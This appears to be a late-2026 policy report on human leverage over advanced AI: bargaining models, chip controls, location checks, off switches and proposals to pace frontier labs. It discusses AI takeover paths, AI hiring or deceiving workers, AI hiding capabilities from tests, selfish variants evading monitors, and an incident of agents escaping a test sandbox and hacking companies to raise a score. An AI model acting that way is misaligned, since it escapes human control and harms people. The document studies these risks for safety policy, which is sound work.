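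Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If that number fell to a few thousand, she says, "coerced people or willing defectors" could do the work. Lee doubts that so few would be enough, because the work is spread around the world. An AI that needs something from a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone at that mine.

Even 50 million people would be well under 1 per cent of humanity, and most of them wouldn't have to side with the AI. They already run mines and power stations for a wage, and could carry on without knowing what the AI was doing with the electricity.

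An AI could get people to do more unusual jobs by hiring, deceiving or threatening them, or by promising to treat them well later. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the AI's activities hard for the authorities to spot. AI can already manage people through a computer to some extent. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real cafe and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

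People who refuse to help have leverage only if the AI can't replace them. Suppose it needs 1,000 technicians of a certain kind:

| People with the necessary skill | Share who must refuse to leave the AI short |
|---|---|
| 1,100 | Just over 9% |
| 2,000 | Just over 50% |
| 10,000 | Just over 90% |
| 1 million | Just over 99.9% |

An AI can make people's refusal to work for it less effective by teaching more people to do the work. Lee thinks an AI could eventually run a whole society by instructing people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them cheaply. He hopes people wouldn't accept this. But even if most refused, an AI that could train almost anyone might still find enough workers.

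The technicians who maintain the most advanced lithography machines are much harder to replace. AI Impacts argues that an AI would find it harder to win over everyone it needs, across many countries, than to persuade a small group it had chosen. If lithography technicians refused to work, they would stop the supply of new chips, but existing chips would keep running for years. Power station workers could stop an AI much sooner, unless it had copies running on other grids.

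Existing chips could last long enough for an AI to replace its human helpers. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in February 2026, Cotra said she expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. It could then use human labour to build robots, and within one or two years those robots might be running chip factories and gathering raw materials. Chips that last five to seven years would easily cover that period. But if Lee's median of 50 years is right, the AI would need people to keep making new chips for decades.

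People may also be reluctant to cut off an AI they depend on, and those best placed to cut its power might be among those with the most to lose. If hospitals, banks and delivery companies rely on the AI, switching it off harms their patients and customers, which gives the AI leverage of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop a system but find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative.

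## Bargaining between people and more capable AI

An AI that needs people to run power stations and repair machines has a reason to keep them alive and working. It may have no reason to leave them as well off as they were before AI, because they might keep working for much less. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this as a bargain over resources. Its main result is that trade with an AI that doesn't care about people protects them only while the AI needs them a great deal or they can do it serious damage.

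### How the model works

The model has two parties, people and AI systems, which divide one unit of resources such as land, energy and materials. It assumes only that AI systems act as if they had goals, which may differ from people's. Four quantities matter most:

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without people. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
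- x̄ is the share of resources that keeps human labour and institutions going. If people get less than this, the AI's productivity falls to θ.
- x_h is the share that leaves people as well off as before AI.
- γ (gamma) is the damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

People had all the resources before AI, but AI makes resources more productive, so people can now live equally well on less. The share they need to live as well as before is x_h. If resources become five times as productive, x_h is 1/5.

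An AI that doesn't care about people gives them resources only to pay for their help. With their help it produces in proportion to what it keeps, 1 − x, where x is the people's share. On its own it produces θ, so it will never give them more than 1 − θ. People need more than x_h to gain, and the AI gets their help only if they receive at least x̄. Both sides can therefore do better than without each other only if:

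θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With x_h = 0.2 and x̄ = 0.1, θ must be below 0.8. The table is for an AI that could produce 100 with all the resources and people's full help.

| AI's independence (θ) | Its output without people | Largest share it would give for their help | Damage people must be able to threaten to get more than 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50% | None |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30% | None |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10% | More than 10 |
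| 1 | 100 | 0% | More than 20 |

Once the AI is fully independent of people, they must be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output. In general, the fraction they can destroy, γ, must exceed x_h. An AI that independent would be better off if people didn't exist, and it pays them only because it would lose more by fighting.

### Why a possible deal may not happen

Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. For people that could be less than they had before AI, because they might lose a war, or lose land and energy to an AI that outbids them. An AI in a very strong bargaining position, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster, would give people enough to keep them working or what they would have if the talks failed, whichever is more.

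In the example, the 10 per cent of resources that keeps people working gives them only 62 per cent of the wellbeing they had before AI. If a breakdown would leave them with half of what they had, 62 per cent is all they get, even if the AI can do nothing without them.

Mohseni also traces one possible path on which the AI grows more capable, more independent and stronger in bargaining. On this path, trade stops keeping people at their old level when the AI is only about a third independent, although a deal that benefits both sides remains possible until the AI is two-thirds independent. Competition among several AIs for human help would raise people's share, but only up to 1 − θ.

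### What the model proves and what it assumes

The condition on θ follows from the model, but Mohseni only assumes that θ will rise. Capability doesn't appear in the condition, so an AI a thousand times as capable that needed people just as much would face the same limit. Mohseni also assumes that, as AI becomes more capable, γ falls, the AI bargains harder, and a breakdown in bargaining harms people more.

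The assumption about γ seems natural. If people can destroy 30 units of output, that is 30 per cent of the output of an AI that produces 100, but only 3 per cent once it produces 1,000. But the share people need can fall too. If resources became 50 times as productive in human hands instead of five times, people would need only 2 per cent of them, and a threat to destroy 3 per cent would be enough. For a fixed amount of damage, leverage therefore runs out only if the AI's output grows faster than the productivity of people's resources. Mohseni thinks this might happen, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

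Once people have no leverage, they depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni measures this as the weight the AI puts on human welfare instead of on its own goal. In the example, a fully independent AI that can produce 100 has to put a weight of at least 97 per cent on human welfare to leave people as well off as before. An AI that can produce 10,000 needs a weight of at least 99.97 per cent. The exact numbers depend on the units, so only the trend towards 100 per cent means much. That trend also depends on the assumption that the AI's appetite for resources grows without limit compared with people's. If people's productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability, the required weight in the example stays at 97 per cent.

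Caring AIs may also be displaced by selfish ones. Suppose AI variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and a caring variant leaves 20 per cent of its resources to people. If monitors catch half of the selfish variants and take 30 per cent of their resources, the average penalty is 15 per cent, so selfish variants spread. If the monitors take 50 per cent instead, the average penalty is 25 per cent and selfish variants die out. But if the monitors are AIs from the same population, selfish variants take over once they make up more than 20 per cent of it.

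### Whether to stop while people still can

People could use their leverage to halt AI development before AI becomes independent. In Mohseni's two-period version of the model, halting keeps the existing terms. Continuing makes the AI more capable and more independent, and the two sides then bargain again. People halt development if they expect worse terms later, even when continuing could make both sides better off.

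A credible promise of good terms later would avoid this waste, but the AI, like any rising power, has trouble making one because it could break its word once it is stronger. Mohseni therefore advises people to build mechanisms for enforcing the AI's promises before they lose the ability to call a halt.

An AI that cares more about people can make them more likely to halt. In one worked example, people halted wastefully in 65 per cent of the possible later situations if the AI gave their welfare no weight, and in 86 per cent if it gave their welfare a weight of 80 per cent. The caring AI gave them such good terms at first that they had more to lose by continuing. The halting disappeared only when the weight exceeded about 99.5 per cent.

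People also need to know when to halt an AI. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has an incentive to appear weak. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to an AI, and tests catch 40 per cent of AIs that hide their abilities. Hiding then gains the AI 60 on average, so it is worthwhile if its drawbacks come to less than that. This is true whether or not the AI cares about people, so people can't infer an AI's intentions from catching it hiding its abilities. The argument holds only if capable AIs are fairly rare, because otherwise people would distrust every low test score. Mohseni concludes that a decision to halt shouldn't depend on capability alone.

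### Which people keep leverage

An AI may need only some people. If any one of several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would if bargaining broke down, however badly the AI needs the supply. The groups could avoid this by bargaining together, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal, as members of a cartel are.

Mohseni works through a case in which 5 per cent of the population controls the computing that AI depends on. Even if the AI puts no weight on human welfare, this elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is 92 per cent independent. When the AI is only half independent, everyone else needs it to put a weight of 81 per cent on human welfare to be better off than before AI.

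The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the majority bargains less effectively and would lose more if bargaining broke down. If the majority matched the elite in both respects, it would need no care from the AI at that point. The example still shows that control of chips could protect the people who have it without protecting anyone else.

### Would a better AI still hire people?

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that most people could have well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage, which depends on what each side gives up to do a job, not on who does it better.

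Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to produce research worth $1,000 or to make ten repairs, while a person can make one repair an hour. The AI is ten times as fast at repairs, but each one uses computing that could have produced research worth $100, so the AI gains by paying a person anything less than $100 to do it. If the AI gets better at research and an hour of computing produces $10,000 worth, it would pay up to $1,000 per repair. Human work can therefore become more valuable as AI improves, provided computing stays scarce.

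Smith makes an exception for the case where energy can be turned into more computing, because starving people to run more AI could then be worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, explain that this depends on which resource limits the AI. People don't consume chips, so an AI that is short of chips gains by hiring them. But people need energy to live. If a person uses ten units of energy for each repair and the AI uses one, an AI that is short of energy would waste nine by hiring the person. Chip factories can't keep up with demand today, but a self-sufficient AI could use energy, land and minerals to build more chips.

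In Smith's argument, people supply labour that frees up computing for better uses. Mohseni accepts that this makes θ less than 1, but the labour must also be worth more than the share people need. In the earlier example, human help would have to add more than 20 to the AI's output. People get the full value of that help only if AIs compete for them and people don't undercut one another. Mohseni also cites economists who find that, once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that would replace the worker. That cost is 100 per repair here, and it would fall if chips became plentiful.

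### Giving AI something to lose

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. At present an AI belongs to the company that made it, which can delete or retrain it at will. They argue that an AI with its own goals would therefore have little to lose by attacking people.

They illustrate this with a game. If people and AI leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000, and if both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left after a war to enforce it.

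Courts can, however, enforce small deals, such as a vaccine in return for computing time. If every deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than a successful attack. An AI that owned property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish it with fines.

That total counts a deal in the distant future as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would just mean more deals were needed, but it also caps the total value of all future deals. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, one deal a week has a present value of only about 3,120, however long the trade lasts, so attacking is still the better option. One deal a day is worth 21,900. Trade therefore has to be frequent or valuable, as well as long-lasting, to keep the peace.

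Even if trade is worth more than war, each side will still attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein hope that giving AI legal rights would reassure both sides. They would not include rights to privacy, to copy itself or to improve itself, because these could let an AI gain power suddenly or hide how strong it had become. They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, although the traders in those cities continued to need each other.

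A peaceful deal can also be a poor one for people. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40 per cent from fighting, so it should accept a peaceful split that gives it more. But if the AI had a 90 per cent chance of winning, people could expect only 8 per cent from a war and might accept little more than that to avoid one. In Mohseni's model with x_h at 0.2, people would need 20 per cent just to be as well off as before AI.

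At first, people could sell land, minerals and computers to the AI, but after that they would have only their labour to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if that labour lost its value and the AI could defeat people with very little effort or loss. They think trade would stop being worthwhile only for an extremely powerful AI.

### An AI that taxes people

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson considers an AI that wants resources, cares nothing for people and is too strong for any government to punish. Thompson argues that such an AI would usually tax people instead of taking everything they have. The idea comes from Mancur Olson's work on dictators, who lose future income if their subjects have no reason to produce.

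Suppose the AI can take metal worth 100 this year, after which people mine so little that it can take only 20 a year. Or it can collect a tax of 60 every year. Compared with the tax, taking everything gains it 40 this year and loses it 40 in every later year. It will choose the tax if it values next year's metal at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could make powerful ones more predatory.

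Thompson adds that if there are rival AIs, people can move to one that takes less. If an AI has only one chance to take anything, people can produce just enough for themselves until it pays them in advance. This strategy comes from the economist Peter Leeson's study of how people traded with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. A patient AI pays, while an impatient one ignores people and leaves them at subsistence.

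In all these situations, people supply output that the AI wants and can't get as well without them. Suppose the AI could run the mines itself after seizing everything, and get 70 a year. It would get 100 in the first year and 70 a year afterwards, compared with 60 a year from taxing, so it would rob people however patient it was. Thompson rules this out by assuming that taxing always brings in more than the AI could get after a robbery, and defends the assumption with comparative advantage. If an AI needs nothing from people, Thompson suggests people might pay it to do less harm, but doesn't say what they could pay with.

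Thompson and Mohseni also set different standards. Thompson asks whether people avoid losing everything. In his model, an AI taxes people but leaves them just enough to keep producing. He says the same reasoning applies to a slave owner who feeds and educates slaves to get more work out of them. Mohseni asks whether people are as well off as before AI. In his model, an AI with strong bargaining power might pay people only the share x̄ that keeps them working. The two models therefore partly agree about what a powerful AI would do.

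### An AI that wants nothing from people

Matthew Barnett argued in a 2024 essay, which Mohseni discusses, that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who want only material comfort would take few resources, so an AI with limited wants would have little to gain by fighting them.

In this case, people don't have to supply anything, because the AI doesn't want what they have. Mohseni agrees that people lose nothing if the AI can get all it wants without taking anything of theirs. But an AI could harm people without fighting them. The United States lost most of its horses and mules when tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. An AI could similarly leave people worse off by outbidding them for land and energy. Barnett's argument is strongest for an AI that can eventually have enough resources, rather than one that can always use more.

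Mohseni adds that people may want to be able to correct the AI as well as live comfortably, and this could leave an AI worse off even if its wants are limited. Suppose people value control as much as comfort, and the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely. To accept a 10 per cent chance of correction, the AI has to put a weight of at least 17 per cent on human welfare, and this rises to 50 per cent for a 50 per cent chance. An AI therefore has to care more about people to accept better oversight willingly.

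### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose leverage without any AI pursuing goals of its own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Companies need workers, and how workers spend their wages shapes what companies sell. About 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders. Even harmful ideologies need living believers to spread them, which limits the damage they can do.

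AI could gradually replace people in all these roles. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to faster rivals, and governments would fear falling behind other countries. People would have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take. This could happen even if each decision were sensible on its own and every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence. The governments of these states live largely on income such as oil revenue, so they can give less attention to citizens whose taxes they don't need. This evidence is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one while earning a great deal from it. Institutions can therefore last after some of the dependence that helped to create them is gone.

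Governments could tax AI companies and share out the money, but people would then depend on the government more than it depended on them. Suppose workers pay 80% of tax revenue. A general strike would quickly bankrupt the government. If AI companies paid 95% instead and most people lived on state payments, the government would lose little revenue in a strike, but it could cut off people's income.

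Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking part of the economy, so they could still have the share x_h that they need in Mohseni's model. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts like this one for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. AI still needs a great many people, and workers or voters who saw their position worsening could delay its progress. Kulveit and colleagues answer a similar objection by arguing that the companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. People would therefore need to act while governments still depended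 on their taxes and work, which might be before most people had noticed any loss.

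## Strategies that would constrain AI through what it depends on

Governments still control much of what AI companies and AI systems need, including chips, electricity and legal permission to operate. Some proposals would use that control against a rival state, some against the companies that build AI, and some against AI systems that might act against people's wishes.

### Limiting the supply of chips

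Computing power is unusually easy to control, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Sastry and colleagues, in a 2024 paper cited by Akimitsu, point out that outsiders can detect and measure computing power, suppliers can withhold it, and very few companies produce it. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide.

The United States and its allies already practice denial, using this control to keep China's AI behind. Smuggling and rented computing are the main threats to the policy for now, and Chinese chips could become a greater threat after 2030.

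The same control could enforce an international limit on training. Chipmakers would sell only to registered data centres, and the United States and China would each be both controller and target. The blog Continuations proposes a rough limit on new computing capacity. It argues that self-improving AI systems would need so much extra capacity that even a rough limit would delay them significantly.

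One objection is that neither country trusts the other. Continuations replies that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't trust each other either, but still limited missiles that their satellites could count. Satellites can count data centres too, but they can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model, so inspectors would need to see what the chips are doing.

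Falling computing needs are a harder problem. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 100,000 chips today, and a country secretly keeps 1,000. The hidden chips would be enough in under two years if the number needed falls 13-fold a year, and in a little over four if it falls threefold a year. A limit might slow that fall, because researchers use a lot of computing to test new algorithms. The two countries could also keep lowering the limit, but eventually it would cover ordinary computers. An agreement like this could delay the capability for a few years, but not indefinitely.

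### Building conditions into the chips

A seller normally loses control of a chip after delivery. The American government, working through Nvidia and other designers, could keep some control over foreign buyers with location checks and with operating licences that expire unless renewed. Both could support denial. Licences would also suit coercion, because the government could threaten not to renew them.

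A location check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Slow connections can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Checks like these could have shown roughly where to look for the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's auditors didn't find at Megaspeed. They wouldn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips in permitted locations.

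The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that location checks would let officials approve more exports without allowing more smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which has 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats behind it according to Legis1, would require them. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* sets out the timetable:

- Exported AI chips would need location checks within 180 days of the bill becoming law.
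- The Commerce Department would have a year to study stronger measures, such as protection against tampering and ways to verify what a chip is doing.
- It could then make those measures compulsory within another two years.

If the bill became law in January 2027, the stronger measures might not be compulsory until January 2030.

The bill cleared a House committee in March 2026, a week after the indictment of a Supermicro co-founder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks' website, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would probably include it. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and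 Senate* (2026). In mid-November the chip bill was still only under consideration for the Senate version.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and hasn't confirmed his account. The bill would also accept inspections, or a company's own statement of where its chips are, which is reliable only if the company is honest. On 30 November, days before its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress, Nvidia promised tighter safeguards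 and more tracking, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026).

Operating licences are further from being ready. Many chips already check for the maker's digital signature when they load software, and a licence could work similarly. But it is hard to make a chip that its owner can't alter, because the owner may be a government with skilled engineers and years to work on it.

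A cut-off would take effect much faster if chips needed a licence to run. Suppose a country's chips last six years and are evenly spread in age. A year after sales stop, the country still has five-sixths of them. But if each chip needs a new licence every 90 days, all of them stop working within 90 days once the supplier stops issuing licences.

Operating licences also give buyers a strong reason to look for other chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any. The more complete the control, the more a buyer would pay for a chip without it, so substitution is the biggest threat to operating licences.

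Existing stockpiles are another weakness. By the end of 2026, the world will have more than 40 million H100-equivalents without licences. If licences started in 2030, chip output doubled every year and chips lasted six years, nearly nine-tenths of working chips would need a licence after three years. But nearly nine-tenths of the unlicensed chips from before 2030 would still be working too, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them.

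### A coalition of supplying countries

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all make products that American AI companies would struggle to replace. As a coalition, they could threaten to withhold these products unless the United States accepted safety limits or shared access to its best models. The aim would be to coerce the United States into an agreement rather than to weaken it. They could make similar demands of China, but they have less to withhold, since China already can't buy the most advanced lithography machines.

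This coalition is harder to break than a cartel. Cartel members sell the same product, so a buyer needs only one of them to defect, whereas chip production needs every stage, so a buyer needs every country that has stopped deliveries to resume them. Suppose each of four countries has an independent 30 per cent chance of giving in to pressure. The chance that at least one gives in, which could be enough to break a cartel, is 76 per cent, but the chance that all four do is less than 1 per cent.

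In practice, the four countries' decisions would be closely linked, because all four rely on the United States for military protection and a single American threat could sway them all. The United States also has leverage over them within the supply chain. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, and the American company Micron could replace some South Korean memory.

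Retaliation is therefore the greatest threat to this strategy. The coalition would also have to wait for results, because American companies could keep using the chips they already had. It might still win a modest concession, such as a seat in talks on safety rules, if agreeing hurt the United States less than the dispute did. Akimitsu found that companies and governments built most of the supply chain's concentration, rather than inheriting it from geology, which suggests that threats would also speed up American efforts to move production home.

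### Keeping people necessary

Governments could keep AI systems dependent on human work by requiring human staff in power stations and chip factories and limiting how many robots companies make. Governments and workers would then control that work and could refuse to help an AI that acted against people's wishes. The main aim is to deny the AI this help, though an AI that expected people to refuse might also agree to terms.

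Governments would need to measure what AI depends on as well as what it can do. They could track each industry through Cotra's stages of automation, count the people who have each scarce skill, and test how long a power station can run without staff.

Mohseni names two developments that would end the dependence: AI that can do all human work, and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing. Officials could see the second development coming, because somebody would have to build the robots and factories. Capability tests give a less reliable warning, because an AI might deliberately do badly on them. Mohseni also allows that new tasks for people may keep appearing, in which case the dependence might not end.

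Commercial pressure is the biggest threat to this strategy. Suppose a job costs $50,000 a year when a person does it and $10,000 when a machine does. Keeping 10 million people in such jobs would cost an extra $400 billion a year, or about a third of 1 per cent of world output. The world could afford that, but a company that kept its staff while its rivals automated would lose business. A law covering every company solves this within one country, and regulators already require licensed human operators in the control rooms of nuclear power stations. Companies would still face pressure from rivals in other countries.

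However, a law requiring people to be present doesn't make an AI need them. If a factory can run itself but the law keeps 500 people in the building, an AI that ignores the law loses nothing when they walk out. To preserve leverage, engineers would have to leave some essential work that only people can do, and governments would have to keep the number of capable robots low.

### Switching off data centres

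Cutting an AI's electricity or network connection would stop it much faster than withholding repairs or new chips. Data centre operators, power companies and governments could all do this. They would need switches that staff can operate by hand, orders that don't pass through systems the AI could alter, and regular drills. Hospitals and banks would need backups, so that people weren't afraid to cut off the AI because of the disruption to those services.

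The greatest danger is that the AI is also running somewhere else. If it runs in 100 data centres and each has a 99 per cent chance of shutting it down in time, the chance that all of them succeed is only 37 per cent.

An AI may also leave the data centre. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training after the incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

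Most hijacked computers would be a poor replacement for a data centre. The largest models need far more memory than a home computer has, and they would run slowly if split across computers in different homes. This protection weakens every year as the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls. Isolating an AI during risky tests is safer than relying on switching it off after it has escaped, but isolation may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents had also been in a locked environment.

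### Spending leverage on time and lasting commitments

People could also use their current leverage to get something that will outlast it. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, is a good candidate because a later shift in power can't undo a discovery. Verified agreements, by contrast, last only while someone can enforce them.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger Zvi defends the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, arguing that companies and governments can't coordinate in time unless someone has prepared the means beforehand.

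The government would be the controller, and it would deny companies the use of some of their own computing. It has to be involved because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which responded to the letter within about a week, suggests four kinds of rule:

- A temporary pause, in which companies could use their computing only to serve outside customers.
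- Minimum shares, such as 70 per cent of computing for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable.
- An age limit, under which companies could automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A risk cap, under which outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe.

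Companies might pass off other work as safety research. The AI Futures Project would therefore make them publish the results and most of the code, so that a company that cheated would be paying for research its rivals could use. Companies might also train models to do badly on capability tests, but the project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks.

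Even with the risk cap, extra time might add little safety. In the project's example, the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent with the cap, which allows each of three companies a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. At that rate, their combined risk would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months, so a longer slowdown would need a stricter cap to stay at that level. The project offers these numbers only as an illustration.

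### Amodei's proposals and their critics

In September 2026 Amodei argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of the most advanced AI. One speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause and wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

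A fixed wait slows AI development proportionally more as research speeds up. If a company takes six months to build each model, a three-month wait cuts its pace by a third. If AI help shortens the building time to one month, the same wait cuts its pace by three-quarters. The AI Futures Project's nine-month age limit would also have its largest effect if progress suddenly accelerated.

Critics doubt that an AI company should be designing the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that inspectors inside banks have influence only because governments can punish banks severely. Karpf was writing about the September plan, under which Anthropic had admitted evaluators voluntarily. The November plan partly addresses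 his objection, because a law could include penalties.

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that slowing frontier development protects the leading company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, but that doesn't settle whether the rules would help it. A waiting period that applies only to much stronger models would slow the leading company first, while expensive audits would burden small companies more.

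Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a cold reception outside Anthropic, although the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had supported the September call. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and could pass a bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House might resist it.

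Competition from China is the greatest threat to an American slowdown. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. But China would slow down only to the extent that its progress depends on copying. If Chinese models are seven months behind, a one-year American pause would put them ahead unless it also delayed China by at least five months.

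### The danger of concentrated power

Licences, computing limits and off switches let somebody shut down other people's AI. A government could use that power against political opponents or to make a company drop its own safety rules, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. A hacker or a capable AI might also seize the controls.

Simple rules leave less room for abuse. The AI Futures Project points out that a minimum computing share applies equally to every leading company, so a government can't easily use it to punish one of them. A risk cap gives officials more discretion.

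Several parties could also share control of a switch. Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to misuse the switch and a 10 per cent chance of failing to act in an emergency. If any one of them can use it alone, the chance that at least one misuses it is 41 per cent. If all five have to agree, misuse is very unlikely, but there is a 41 per cent chance that the switch can't be used in an emergency. Requiring any three of the five reduces both chances to less than 1 per cent, provided the keyholders are independent.

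Denying governments these powers would still leave power concentrated, because a few companies already decide what the strongest AI systems may do.

### How the proposals compare

The ratings in this table are rough judgements for late 2026. For proposals aimed at AI systems, diversion means that the system gets human help or computing power elsewhere.

| Proposal | Time to substitute | Ease of diversion | Unity of controllers | Exposure to retaliation |
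|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding chips from a rival state | Long: China may need more than a decade to make the best lithography machines | High: smugglers and cloud companies have supplied many chips | Medium: allies cooperate, but sellers want Chinese customers | High: China can withhold rare earths |
| International limit on training | Medium: better algorithms could make a small hidden stock sufficient in two to four years | Medium: large data centres are visible, but their use isn't | Low: each side gains by cheating | Medium: either side can leave and resume training |
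| Location checks and operating licences | Medium: buyers can turn to weaker Chinese chips | Medium: checks can expose smuggling but not renting, and owners may tamper with chips | Medium: Congress is keener than the industry | Medium: China can ban or discourage purchases |
| Coalition of supplying countries | Long for lithography, shorter for packaging and memory | Low: the machines are few, huge and need the maker's engineers | Low: each member has its own relationship with the United States | Very high: members rely on American protection |
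| Keeping people necessary | Uncertain: forecasts range from a few years to several decades | High: an AI could hire or deceive other workers | Low: companies and countries gain by automating | Low now, but higher as AI controls more |
| Switching off data centres | Short: an AI can copy itself quickly if it has somewhere to run | Medium: the best chips are in known places, but stolen access is hard to trace | Medium: many operators must act together | Rising: hospitals and banks increasingly rely on AI |
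| Pacing American AI companies | Medium: companies can make progress with less computing | Medium: they can disguise research, though inside evaluators make this harder | Medium: several company heads support it, but the White House may not | Medium: companies can lobby or move work abroad |
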